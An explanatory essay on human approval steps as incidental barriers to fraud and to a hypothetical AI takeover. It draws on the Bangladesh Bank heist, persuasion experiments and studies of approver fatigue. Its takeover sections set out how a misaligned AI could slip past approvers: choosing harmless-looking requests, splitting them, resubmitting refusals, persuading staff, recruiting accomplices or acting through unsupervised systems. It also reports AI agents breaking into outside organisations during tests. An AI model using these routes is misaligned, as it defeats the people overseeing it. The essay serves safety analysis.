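# Human approval steps as accidental safety barriers, and what automation removes

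## What is a human approval step, and how can it be a safety barrier by accident?

An approval step is a point in a process where an action waits until a named person agrees to it. For example, a finance manager releases a payment that a clerk has entered, a second engineer reviews a code change before it goes live, or a safety officer signs the order for a hazardous reagent. Organisations introduced these steps long before anyone worried about AI, to catch fraud and honest mistakes and to know who was liable when something went wrong.

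An incidental barrier is a step set up for one purpose that also hinders a harm nobody designed it against. For example, if a hospital makes a pharmacist countersign large drug orders to reduce stock losses, the signature also slows a poisoner. A step set up to hinder a particular harm is a deliberate barrier. Which label applies depends on the harm. A bank's sanctions check is a deliberate barrier to payments to sanctioned firms and, at most, an incidental barrier to theft.

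The distinction matters to people who work on AI safety because software now starts many actions that people used to start. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, rather than only answering questions. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over human affairs in a way that people cannot reverse. Nobody designed invoice countersignatures to prevent an AI takeover, so if they hinder one, they are an incidental barrier.

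### Approving, watching and auditing

Many approval steps rest on separation of duties, the rule that one person may not both start and approve the same transaction. Banks often call this "maker-checker", because the maker enters the payment and the checker releases it. It is also known as the "four eyes" rule. A dishonest clerk then needs to find an accomplice, fool a colleague or steal a colleague's password. These are also the rule's weak points, since it offers little protection against two people who collude or an intruder who holds both logins.

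Many forms of human oversight do not make a process wait. A supervisor may watch it run and be able to stop it, or an auditor may review the records a month later. The simplest way to tell these apart from an approval step is to ask what happens if the person does nothing, perhaps because they are asleep or have not noticed. A payment that needs approval stays where it is, while one that a supervisor is only watching goes out. By the time of an audit, the payment has already gone out and may not be recoverable.

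Accountants call a check that acts before a transaction a preventive control, and one that finds problems afterwards a detective control. In its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, tells federal managers to prioritize preventive controls. This makes sense for money, which can cross several borders in a day. But an auditor can compare a thousand past transactions and find a pattern that someone checking them one at a time would miss.

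The same choice arises in the design of AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much freedom developers should give agents, ranks them by the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent whose user is an approver is one level from the top. The essay treats autonomy as a decision developers make separately from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before each action. In the essay, the user can also be another AI system, so an "approver" need not be a person, whereas a human approval step requires one.

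### What an approver supplies

An approver supplies delay, attention, a separate judgment, knowledge of context, the power to refuse, and a record with someone answerable for it. Procedures seldom list these, perhaps because one person usually supplies them all, but some can be present without the others.

The delay an approval step causes can also act as a safety barrier, and it requires no skill from the checker. While a request waits in a queue, new information can arrive. For example, a colleague might mention that the supplier has gone bankrupt, or the real owner of the account might phone. Delay also limits how many requests can go through. A checker who takes two minutes over each payment can check at most 240 in an eight-hour day, however fast the requests come in.

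Attention means that somebody looks at this particular request. It differs from judgment, because a person may look at a request without forming their own view of it. A separate judgment comes from someone who did not prepare the request, has no stake in it, and preferably does not share the maker's mistakes. An attacker who has deceived or corrupted the maker then has to deceive or corrupt a second person.

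Knowledge of context covers everything relevant that the request form leaves out. An experienced approver knows that a particular customer never pays individuals, or that the laboratory closed the project last spring. Nobody wrote these facts down as rules because nobody expected to need them.

An approver, unlike a witness, can refuse. This power is most useful when approvers can refuse because they feel uneasy, without needing proof, and when a superior cannot quietly overturn the refusal. Approval also leaves a record with the approver's name on it, which gives investigators a place to start and the approver a personal reason to be careful.

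When an approver becomes a rubber stamp, approving requests without really reviewing them, the approval step still adds a delay and leaves a record, but it loses most of its other safety benefits. How often this happens in practice has to be measured.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, began sending payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept its dollar reserves. The orders totalled about $951 million and were sent over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Reuters reporters Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the theft from interviews, emails and payment messages, found that the thieves had obtained the credentials of a SWIFT operator at the bank. The orders therefore looked genuine to the network. The Department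 of Justice, which later charged a North Korean programmer over the theft, calls the messages "fraudulently authenticated".

The New York Fed handled some $800 billion of payments a day, so the sum did not stand out. But anyone who knew the account would have found the pattern of instructions strange. According to a source close to Bangladesh Bank whom Das and Spicer cite, the bank had sent 285 payment instructions in the eight months to January 2016, fewer than two per working day, and none had gone to an individual. Now 35 arrived within hours, most naming individuals. The unit, though, had only about ten people processing payment requests, and most transactions went through without involving any of them.

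All 35 orders lacked the names of correspondent banks, the intermediaries that pass a payment along, and the New York Fed rejected them. The thieves filled in the missing names and sent the orders again. This time the New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million: $20 million to a foundation in Sri Lanka and $81 million to four accounts in Manila. Das and Spicer report that these five went through automatically, so there was no human approval step in New York for the money that left.

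The Fed held the other 30. Das and Spicer attribute this to luck, and a person familiar with the Fed's handling of the matter called the outcome a "total fluke". The Manila accounts were at a bank branch with "Jupiter" in its address, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Neither had anything to do with the theft, but the match led staff to look more closely.

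The following weekend shows the difference between approving and auditing. On Thursday evening, New York Fed staff sent Bangladesh Bank a query about 12 of the orders. On Friday they sent two more messages, one about four of the five payments they had already made and one about the 30 orders they were holding. It was the weekend in Dhaka, and the thieves had disabled the printer and software through which the bank received its SWIFT messages, so staff there did not read the queries until Saturday afternoon. They then tried to reach New York through an email address and phone numbers that the New York Fed monitored only on weekdays. While New York waited for an answer, the 30 held orders stayed unpaid, but the $81 million already paid kept moving. The thieves' associates had almost completely emptied the Manila accounts by Tuesday, according to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), a lawsuit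 against the Manila bank and others.

That lawsuit also gives one party's allegations about the human checks in Manila. An operations manager at the receiving bank noticed large transfers into accounts that had been dormant for nearly nine months, and raised the alarm. The bank put a hold on the accounts, but senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. Earlier that day, the branch had used a withdrawal slip to move $22.7 million for a customer who did not exist. The slip named one officer as approver and another as reviewer, so on paper the duties were separated.

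The Sri Lankan payment failed for another reason. According to the first published account, Reuters' *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016), the thieves misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", which prompted Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, to ask Bangladesh Bank for clarification. Bangladesh Bank then stopped the payment.

### Where the accounts differ, and which stops were accidental

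The sources disagree about who caught the misspelling, and even about how the word was misspelled. Bangladesh Bank gives it as "Fundation" and credits Pan Asia Banking Corporation, the Sri Lankan bank at the end of the chain, whose staff also found the amount unusual. An earlier report in The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, has the same spelling but credits Deutsche Bank. The two accounts may be compatible. The Daily Star's *BB honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016’s reserve heist* reports that an official at Pan Asia thought the transfer too big for a country like Sri Lanka, and that the bank referred it to Deutsche Bank. Bangladesh Bank evidently accepts that Pan Asia played a part, since it gave the Pan Asia bankers an award in July 2025, according to Ada Derana's *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025).

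A smaller dispute concerns the number of orders. Bangladesh Bank counts 36 original orders, of which only the Sri Lankan one was complete; the New York Fed rejected the other 35, and the thieves, in their haste, sent only 34 of them again. On either count, five orders were paid and 30 were not.

The reason for the hold matters more, but accounts of it differ. According to Bentley (2016), the New York Fed said that it stopped the 30 orders for a sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* cites an internal Bangladesh Bank document that attributes the hold to missing details about the beneficiaries; Fortune (2016) gives the reason as "questions about the recipients". Bangladeshi officials at first told Reuters that the number of orders and the private payees had aroused suspicion. The sanctions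 version seems the best supported, because the New York Fed's general counsel gave it in a letter to Congress and because it doesn't make the Fed look particularly good. It is less clear whether a person or a program spotted the word. White and Lee, in *The Lazarus heist*, say the Fed's automated systems did, while Das and Spicer say it was found during Friday's manual review.

The name Jupiter doesn't fully explain which payments were stopped, because the four payments to Manila also carried it and still went out. The reason may be timing, since staff could stop only the orders that were still waiting when they looked. By Bangladesh Bank's chronology, those four left New York between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m., near the start of the second batch, and the general counsel's letter says that staff flagged other orders after the five payments had gone.

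The stops were different kinds of barriers to theft. The rejection for bad formatting was incidental, because the rule exists only since a payment can't be delivered without a correspondent bank. It delayed the thieves by a few hours, and they got past it on their first attempt. The sanctions hold was also incidental, and it was accidental in a further sense because the match was false. The check would have found nothing if the thieves had opened their accounts at a branch on another street. The query about the spelling depended on the thieves' carelessness. The doubt about the size of the Sri Lankan transfer came from someone who knew what payments to that country normally look like, and it would probably have arisen even if the spelling had been perfect.

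The deliberate barriers did worse. SWIFT authentication is meant to keep out unauthorised orders, but the thieves got through it with stolen credentials. They also shut down the printer that produced Bangladesh Bank's paper record of transfers. The New York Fed monitored for unusual transactions, but usually on the day after the request. The thieves had studied the bank for about a year and prepared for the defences they knew about, but it was hard to prepare for a coincidental match between a Manila street name and a name on a sanctions list.

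This is limited evidence, because it is a single case that became famous for its flukes. Thefts in which no odd word turned up get less attention. A check that works by coincidence cannot be relied on to work again. The New York Fed seems to have reached the same conclusion, because it then added deliberate barriers. Its *Statement Regarding Cyber Efforts* (2016) reported closer monitoring of certain jurisdictions and types of transaction, and a source told Das and Spicer that the bank had also opened a 24-hour emergency line for its roughly 250 account holders.

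## Why would an AI takeover have to get past human approvals?

An AI system runs on computers that somebody else owns, and it has no bank account or hands of its own. To take control of human affairs it would need things that people now hold, and people often release those things only once somebody has agreed. The argument that approval steps hinder a takeover starts from this dependence:

1. A misaligned AI with a large enough goal would have a use for power, because power helps with most goals.
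2. Power over human affairs requires money, computing capacity, materials, access to systems and places, and the compliance of other people.
3. People hold all of these, and many of them change hands only when a named person agrees.
4. A takeover therefore has to get many requests past people who could refuse them, or find a way around those people.
5. A refusal can cost the plan more than the thing requested, because the person who refuses may ask where the request came from.

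*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of routes to extinction or permanent loss of control, points out that extra resources or continued operation can help a system finish a task even when neither is its goal. Whether a system seeks them depends on how it works and on the limits around it. A capable AI therefore won't necessarily seek power, and the rest of the argument concerns only those that do.

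The items in the second step differ in how easily an AI could get them without asking. It could steal access, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves did when they obtained a SWIFT operator's credentials, and use that access to steal money. It could also steal computing capacity by running on machines it had broken into, though the owner might notice. Materials are harder to get because somebody has to load them onto a lorry and somebody else has to take delivery. Compliance is probably the hardest, because soldiers, tax officials and power-station engineers would have to keep following orders, perhaps even after it became fairly obvious where the orders came from.

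The fifth step matters because a takeover needs secrecy for longer than a theft does. The thieves in Dhaka needed only a weekend, while a misaligned AI would need to stay unnoticed until people could no longer reverse what it had done. *Takeover Not Required* is an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for developers to stop before AI becomes too powerful to control. It describes two ways a dangerous system could gain the capacity to act. Either nobody notices, or the system is strong enough to overcome resistance. Early in a plan, the system can only rely on going unnoticed, so a single suspicious clerk could do the plan a lot of damage.

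Sienicki and Sienicki treat a catastrophe as a chain of transitions that barriers could interrupt, and insist that each transition needs its own evidence. By that standard, deceiving one clerk doesn't show that an AI could take over a country. A takeover might also still succeed when one approval step holds, because there may be another route.

### What coups show about cooperation

People who seize power have nearly always needed help. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI systems that companies use internally, notes that traditional coups require numerous human conspirators. It argues that highly advanced AI could let a small group carry out a coup, and that the AI system itself could join the plot or act alone. On this view, the need for helpers has been a safeguard, and AI weakens it by supplying labour that doesn't have to be persuaded.

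*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same safeguard for governments already in power. Police, soldiers and intelligence officers come from the population, so a government that harms the population too much risks having its own forces overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Civil servants can also restrain a government, though less strongly, because they have some discretion in how they apply the law.

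An order goes unfulfilled if soldiers do nothing, just as a payment isn't made if nobody signs it, so soldiers act as a check even though they don't formally approve orders. This check is an incidental barrier, because armies employed people for lack of an alternative.

Nuclear weapons are the highest-stakes case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war, and asks whether military AI systems could allow the kind of disobedience that human control made possible. It also suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, which would make an accidental barrier deliberate.

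None of this makes human refusal dependable. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide, and many people took part in those crimes willingly. The need for cooperation raises the number of people who have to go along, but whether that helps depends on how likely each of them is to object.

### The arithmetic of several approvers

Suppose a plan needs approval from *k* people. Each of them catches a bad request with probability *p*, they judge independently of one another, and a single catch ends the plan. One approver lets the request through with probability 1 − *p*, so the plan passes all of them with probability

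(1 − *p*)^*k*

If each approver independently has a 13.6% chance of catching a bad request, a figure from research on human reviewers, a bad plan that needs five approvals gets through 48% of the time, and one that needs ten gets through 23% of the time. So even approvers who each miss more than six in seven bad requests would together stop most bad plans that need ten approvals.

This is an illustration, not an estimate. The result depends heavily on *p*, which the AI can partly influence by choosing requests that look harmless. An approver has little reason to object to an order for a common solvent or a modest cloud-computing contract. The table shows the result if the AI lowers the catch rate to 2% by choosing its requests carefully.

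| Approvals needed | Plan passes if *p* = 0.136 | Plan passes if *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 5 | 48% | 90% |
| 10 | 23% | 82% |
| 20 | 5% | 67% |

However, an AI that can ask only for small, ordinary things may need many more approvals, so the number of approvals *k* rises as the catch rate *p* falls. At a 2% catch rate, a plan has an even chance of discovery after about 34 approvals, compared with about five at 13.6%. Splitting one large request into seven small ones would therefore leave the AI's chance of discovery roughly unchanged.

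The next weak point is the assumption that approvers catch bad requests independently. If all ten share the same blind spots, so that they all catch a plan or all miss it, then ten are no better than one and the plan passes 86% of the time. Partly shared blind spots also matter. Suppose that half of all plans consist of requests that no approver could recognise as bad, and that each approver catches 27.2% of requests in the other half. The average catch rate is still 13.6%, but the average chance of passing ten approvers rises from 23% to 52%. AI reviewers could make this worse, since copies of one model are likely to share its flaws. The formula also leaves out a possible benefit of communication, since approvers who talk to each other may notice that ten requests are odd together even when none is odd alone.

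The most optimistic assumption may be that one catch ends the plan. The Bangladesh Bank thieves corrected their rejected orders and sent them again. Suppose an AI could take every refused request to a second approver without prompting an inquiry. It would then fail at a given step only if both approvers caught it, which at *p* = 0.136 happens less than 2% of the time. It would get through ten such steps 83% of the time, compared with 23% if one catch ended the plan. The difference comes entirely from how the organisation responds to a refusal. Even inattentive approvers are a serious obstacle if a refusal sets off an inquiry, but only a minor one if the requester can simply resubmit.

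### Could the AI talk the approver round?

An approver who doubts a request may still agree to it after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of current models with that of skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

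The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching from a tool built around the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

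The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that the other side had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

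That last finding is a problem for an approver who relies on what the requester writes. But the result about speed suggests that an organisation could defend itself by restricting an AI agent to a short written request and letting the approver answer later. This would remove the lead the models had over the best human persuaders in these experiments. The agent would still be persuasive, because the restricted models did as well as coached champions, and very few invoices come with an advocate that skilled.

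It is unclear how much of this applies to approvals, because the participants were volunteers talking to strangers about questions on which they were free to think what they liked, with at most £1 at stake. Nobody asked them to break a rule or put their job at risk. An approver can also check a request outside the conversation, for example by phoning the supplier or looking at a ledger that the agent cannot edit. Even in the experiments, many people held out. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. If each approver who opposed a request had an independent 48% chance of giving way, a plan that required converting five of them would succeed about 2.5% of the time. An AI would prefer approvers who had no objection to begin with, so this figure reflects the difficulty of overcoming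 resistance more than the chance of a takeover.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half months. This fading offers little protection for a payment, because the approver has to agree only once and the money is gone by the time any doubts return. It matters more for ongoing compliance, because an AI that relied on persuasion to keep officials obedient might have to keep persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

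On balance, the persuasion evidence is a reason to use a lower *p* in the formula, perhaps much lower where approvers chat freely with the agent, but not to set it to zero. Trying to persuade an approver is also risky for the agent, because an eloquent 300-word argument for a routine purchase gives a clerk a new reason to question it and a transcript to show someone else.

### Acting where nobody is asked

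An AI could also avoid human approvers by acting through systems that do not require approval. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

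In these accounts, the barriers that failed were technical. The agents did not deceive an approver, because there was no approval step between them and the target. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can take consequential actions against outside organisations by a route that requires no human approval. It is not evidence of an AI seeking power, because METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

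In the formula, *k* is therefore the number of approvals on the easiest route. If that route has none, approvals on the other routes add no protection. For example, if a company requires three signatures for a new server but lets any program with the right password start one, *k* is zero for an intruder who has the password. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that blocking an essential transition lowers the risk from one pathway, but the alternatives still need examining.

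A break-in supplies only some of what a takeover needs. It gives an AI access, and perhaps data and computing capacity, but to turn these into materials or compliance, the AI has to deal with people again. The Bangladesh Bank thieves had the access they needed, yet most of the money they tried to transfer never left New York. The transfers that did go through were processed automatically. So an AI that could stay entirely within automated systems for long enough would face far fewer people than this argument assumes. How far that is possible depends on how many such systems there are and how well they connect, which has been changing quickly.

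### Recruiting accomplices

An AI could also defeat separation of duties by finding a human accomplice. It might pay a person, threaten them, or convince them that its cause is good. The accomplice wouldn't need to know who was behind the request, since many people already take emailed instructions from a manager they have never met. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system without direct access to tools can still have effects through people who act on its output.

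An accomplice who works as an approver cuts the catch rate from 13.6% or 50% to zero. A senior accomplice can also overrule other approvers, as Bangladesh Bank alleges that managers did in Manila.

But the risk of exposure also compounds with recruitment, because each person the AI approaches may refuse and report it. If each of ten people had an independent 10% chance of reporting the approach, the plan would stay secret only 35% of the time. People who are approached also have clearer evidence that something is wrong than approvers do, since a bribe or a strange proposal is more suspicious than an invoice. These risks are presumably why ordinary conspirators recruit cautiously and mostly among people they know, which would be harder for an AI without long-standing relationships.

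An accomplice with ambitions of their own is more dangerous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists people with privileged or illicit access to AI systems among those who could carry out a coup. The AI may not have to recruit anybody if a powerful person has already decided to use it. That person has a motive to remove approval steps, since the point of using AI is to need fewer human helpers. Removing those steps would also remove the people best placed to notice if the AI started to act for itself, so someone preparing a human takeover can make an AI takeover easier too.

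### Waiting for people to hand over authority

The remaining way around human approvers is for people to replace them while the AI does nothing suspicious. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems will need people less, and people's votes and purchases will then lose influence too. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need to please its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues can neglect theirs.

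Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to competitors that cede control to AI. *Takeover Not Required* gives the example of two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One has a team study each recommended trade before carrying it out, and the other follows the recommendations blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day. It avoids the delay that makes the first firm's approval step useful as a barrier.

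States have a further incentive to automate. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems that remain under control appeal to governments that value control because they do not build rival power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction. Staff who refuse a bad order protect citizens, but whoever gave the order sees the refusal as a defect.

The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes bad requests that an approver might catch, and in this scenario each request may be sensible for the person who agrees to it. A finance director who lets software pay invoices under £500 without a signature saves money and is probably not making a mistake. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many systems and no single defining event. According to the paper, much of the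 risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society integrates AI and in whether people's needs are still met.

This objection has two versions, which call for different replies. In one, a misaligned AI deliberately behaves well until people have given it enough authority. Waiting is risky for such a system. *Takeover Not Required* itself observes that most users readily switch when a better model appears, so developers may replace an AI that waits, perhaps with a successor that has different goals. Waiting also gives researchers more time to discover its intentions. In the other version, no AI has a plan, so the risks of waiting don't apply. The only reply is that people may object to the drift itself.

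In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when customers who expect a bank to fail rush to withdraw their savings. Expectations about AI could similarly produce mass movements, political conflict and abrupt reversals long before the process was complete.

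This seems right as a criticism of any forecast in which everyone stays passive. It is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, or that it would save approval steps in particular. People may also organise to defend the AI systems they depend on. *Takeover Not Required* describes how, after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electric power nationwide for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected to the lost production and the danger to life, so people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. A hospital that saves twice as many patients with AI would face much stronger objections if it proposed to stop using it. Approval steps may well be easier to keep than to restore, which would make the early decisions to remove them more important than they look.

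Gradual disempowerment weakens the argument more than the other objections do. Persuasion, break-ins and recruitment are ways for an AI to get past approvers, and each carries some risk of discovery. In gradual disempowerment, people have generally agreed to remove the approvers, so the AI doesn't have to get past them.

### At which level of capability does the barrier matter most?

Approval steps do little to prevent a takeover by a weak AI, because a weak AI could not take over anyway. They may still catch its mistakes, which is a good but separate reason to have them.

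Approval steps probably also do little against a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people in every intellectual capacity. It might make requests that no approver could fault, or find routes that nobody had thought to guard. It might also propose plans too complicated for approvers to follow, who would then have to trust it or do without the benefits. *Takeover Not Required* adds that the first system able to threaten everyone is likely to be one that already runs much of the economy, since people give the most work to the best model they have.

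The barrier matters most when an AI can make and pursue a long plan but still depends on people to provide hardware and supplies and to follow its instructions, and cannot count on deceiving all of them. Its plan needs many approvals, each with a small chance of exposing it, and people could still switch the AI off if they found out. Under these conditions, requiring ten approvals instead of five, or following up refusals properly, would meaningfully reduce the AI's chance of success.

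Whether human approvals can stop a system depends on what it needs from people, and general intelligence is only a rough guide to that. Sienicki and Sienicki note that control can become inadequate even if AI does not surpass people in every domain, for instance when limited systems operate at large scale or connect to consequential decisions. The 2026 break-ins suggest that agents can already operate without permission in some computer networks, though they still depend on people for almost everything physical. A system might therefore be able to bypass one kind of approval while still depending heavily on another.

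Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between consequential changes in AI capability with the time institutions need to assess them and respond. If capability changes faster than institutions can respond, approval steps can help by slowing what a new system can do before anyone understands it. But commercial pressure to remove those steps is likely to be greatest in the same period, because a system that could carry out a long plan against its owners could also do a great deal of useful work for them without supervision.

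## How reliably do human approvers stop a bad request?

The 13.6% catch rate in the arithmetic above comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the developer each command that needs permission and waits for an answer. In August 2026, Anthropic switched many customers to a mode in which the answer comes from an AI reviewer, a model that approves or refuses another AI agent's actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the experiment as part of the case for the change.

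Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (14%) refused it. An AI reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The AI reviewer's rate stayed the same throughout.

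The human testers added very little to the AI reviewer. They caught only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. If their mistakes had been independent of the AI reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that got past the AI reviewer seem to have been harder for people too, which weakens the hope that human and AI checks will cover each other's gaps.

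There are several reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic sells the product, chose the test and published the result while announcing a change that the result supports. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the AI reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points, not from tracking the same people over time.

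The test environment probably made people look less careful than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have guessed, correctly, that approving a command would do no harm. But the commands were obviously dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than anything a competent deceiver would send.

Anthropic also compared sessions from real work that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This makes it harder to attribute the whole result to bored testers. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes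 to live systems themselves.

### Two experiments with higher catch rates

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. In one version, 34 people had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The participants blocked about 60% of such actions, letting through 96 of 238.

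That is more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, even though a lounge pass is much less alarming than a dangerous command. Two differences probably explain much of the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were out of bounds, so participants soon had reason to pay attention. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient.

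Some of the approvals weren't really lapses, either. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Part of the purpose of approval is to let people agree to things they like but didn't request. This also lets an AI agent gradually extend what it does by proposing such things.

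Reviewing finished work is harder than judging a single action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%.

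They also usually didn't realise they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where someone handed in defective code, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't find its weak approvals by asking approvers how sure they are. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, because people who caught one defect and missed the other usually said they had checked the first more carefully.

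### Too many requests, and too few bad ones

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them, and it grows with the number of requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build AI agents, call it a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it. An attacker could get even an unconvincing request approved by sending many dull ones first.

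Doctors were overriding computer warnings long before AI agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's computer may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that among 112 primary care clinicians, acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit.

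A high override rate doesn't prove that approvers aren't reading the alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. Most alerts a doctor sees may be irrelevant to the patient, and ignoring those leaves more time for the ones that matter. Users of coding tools also approve nearly every prompt, and nearly every prompt is harmless. An approval rate alone therefore can't show whether an approver is checking honest requests carefully or not looking at them.

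Approvers may also have practical reasons to stop reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a person who approves a short command to run a script has in effect approved everything in the script.

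A second cause, which would remain even if approvers never got tired, is that people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a bit like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

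Experts show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%.

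In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced the effect to people demanding more evidence before they reported a target. They could still tell a target from clutter. Their reluctance is usually sensible, because an alarm about a very rare event is usually false. Several attempts to correct it failed, but a short spell of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept people alert through a subsequent stretch of rare ones.

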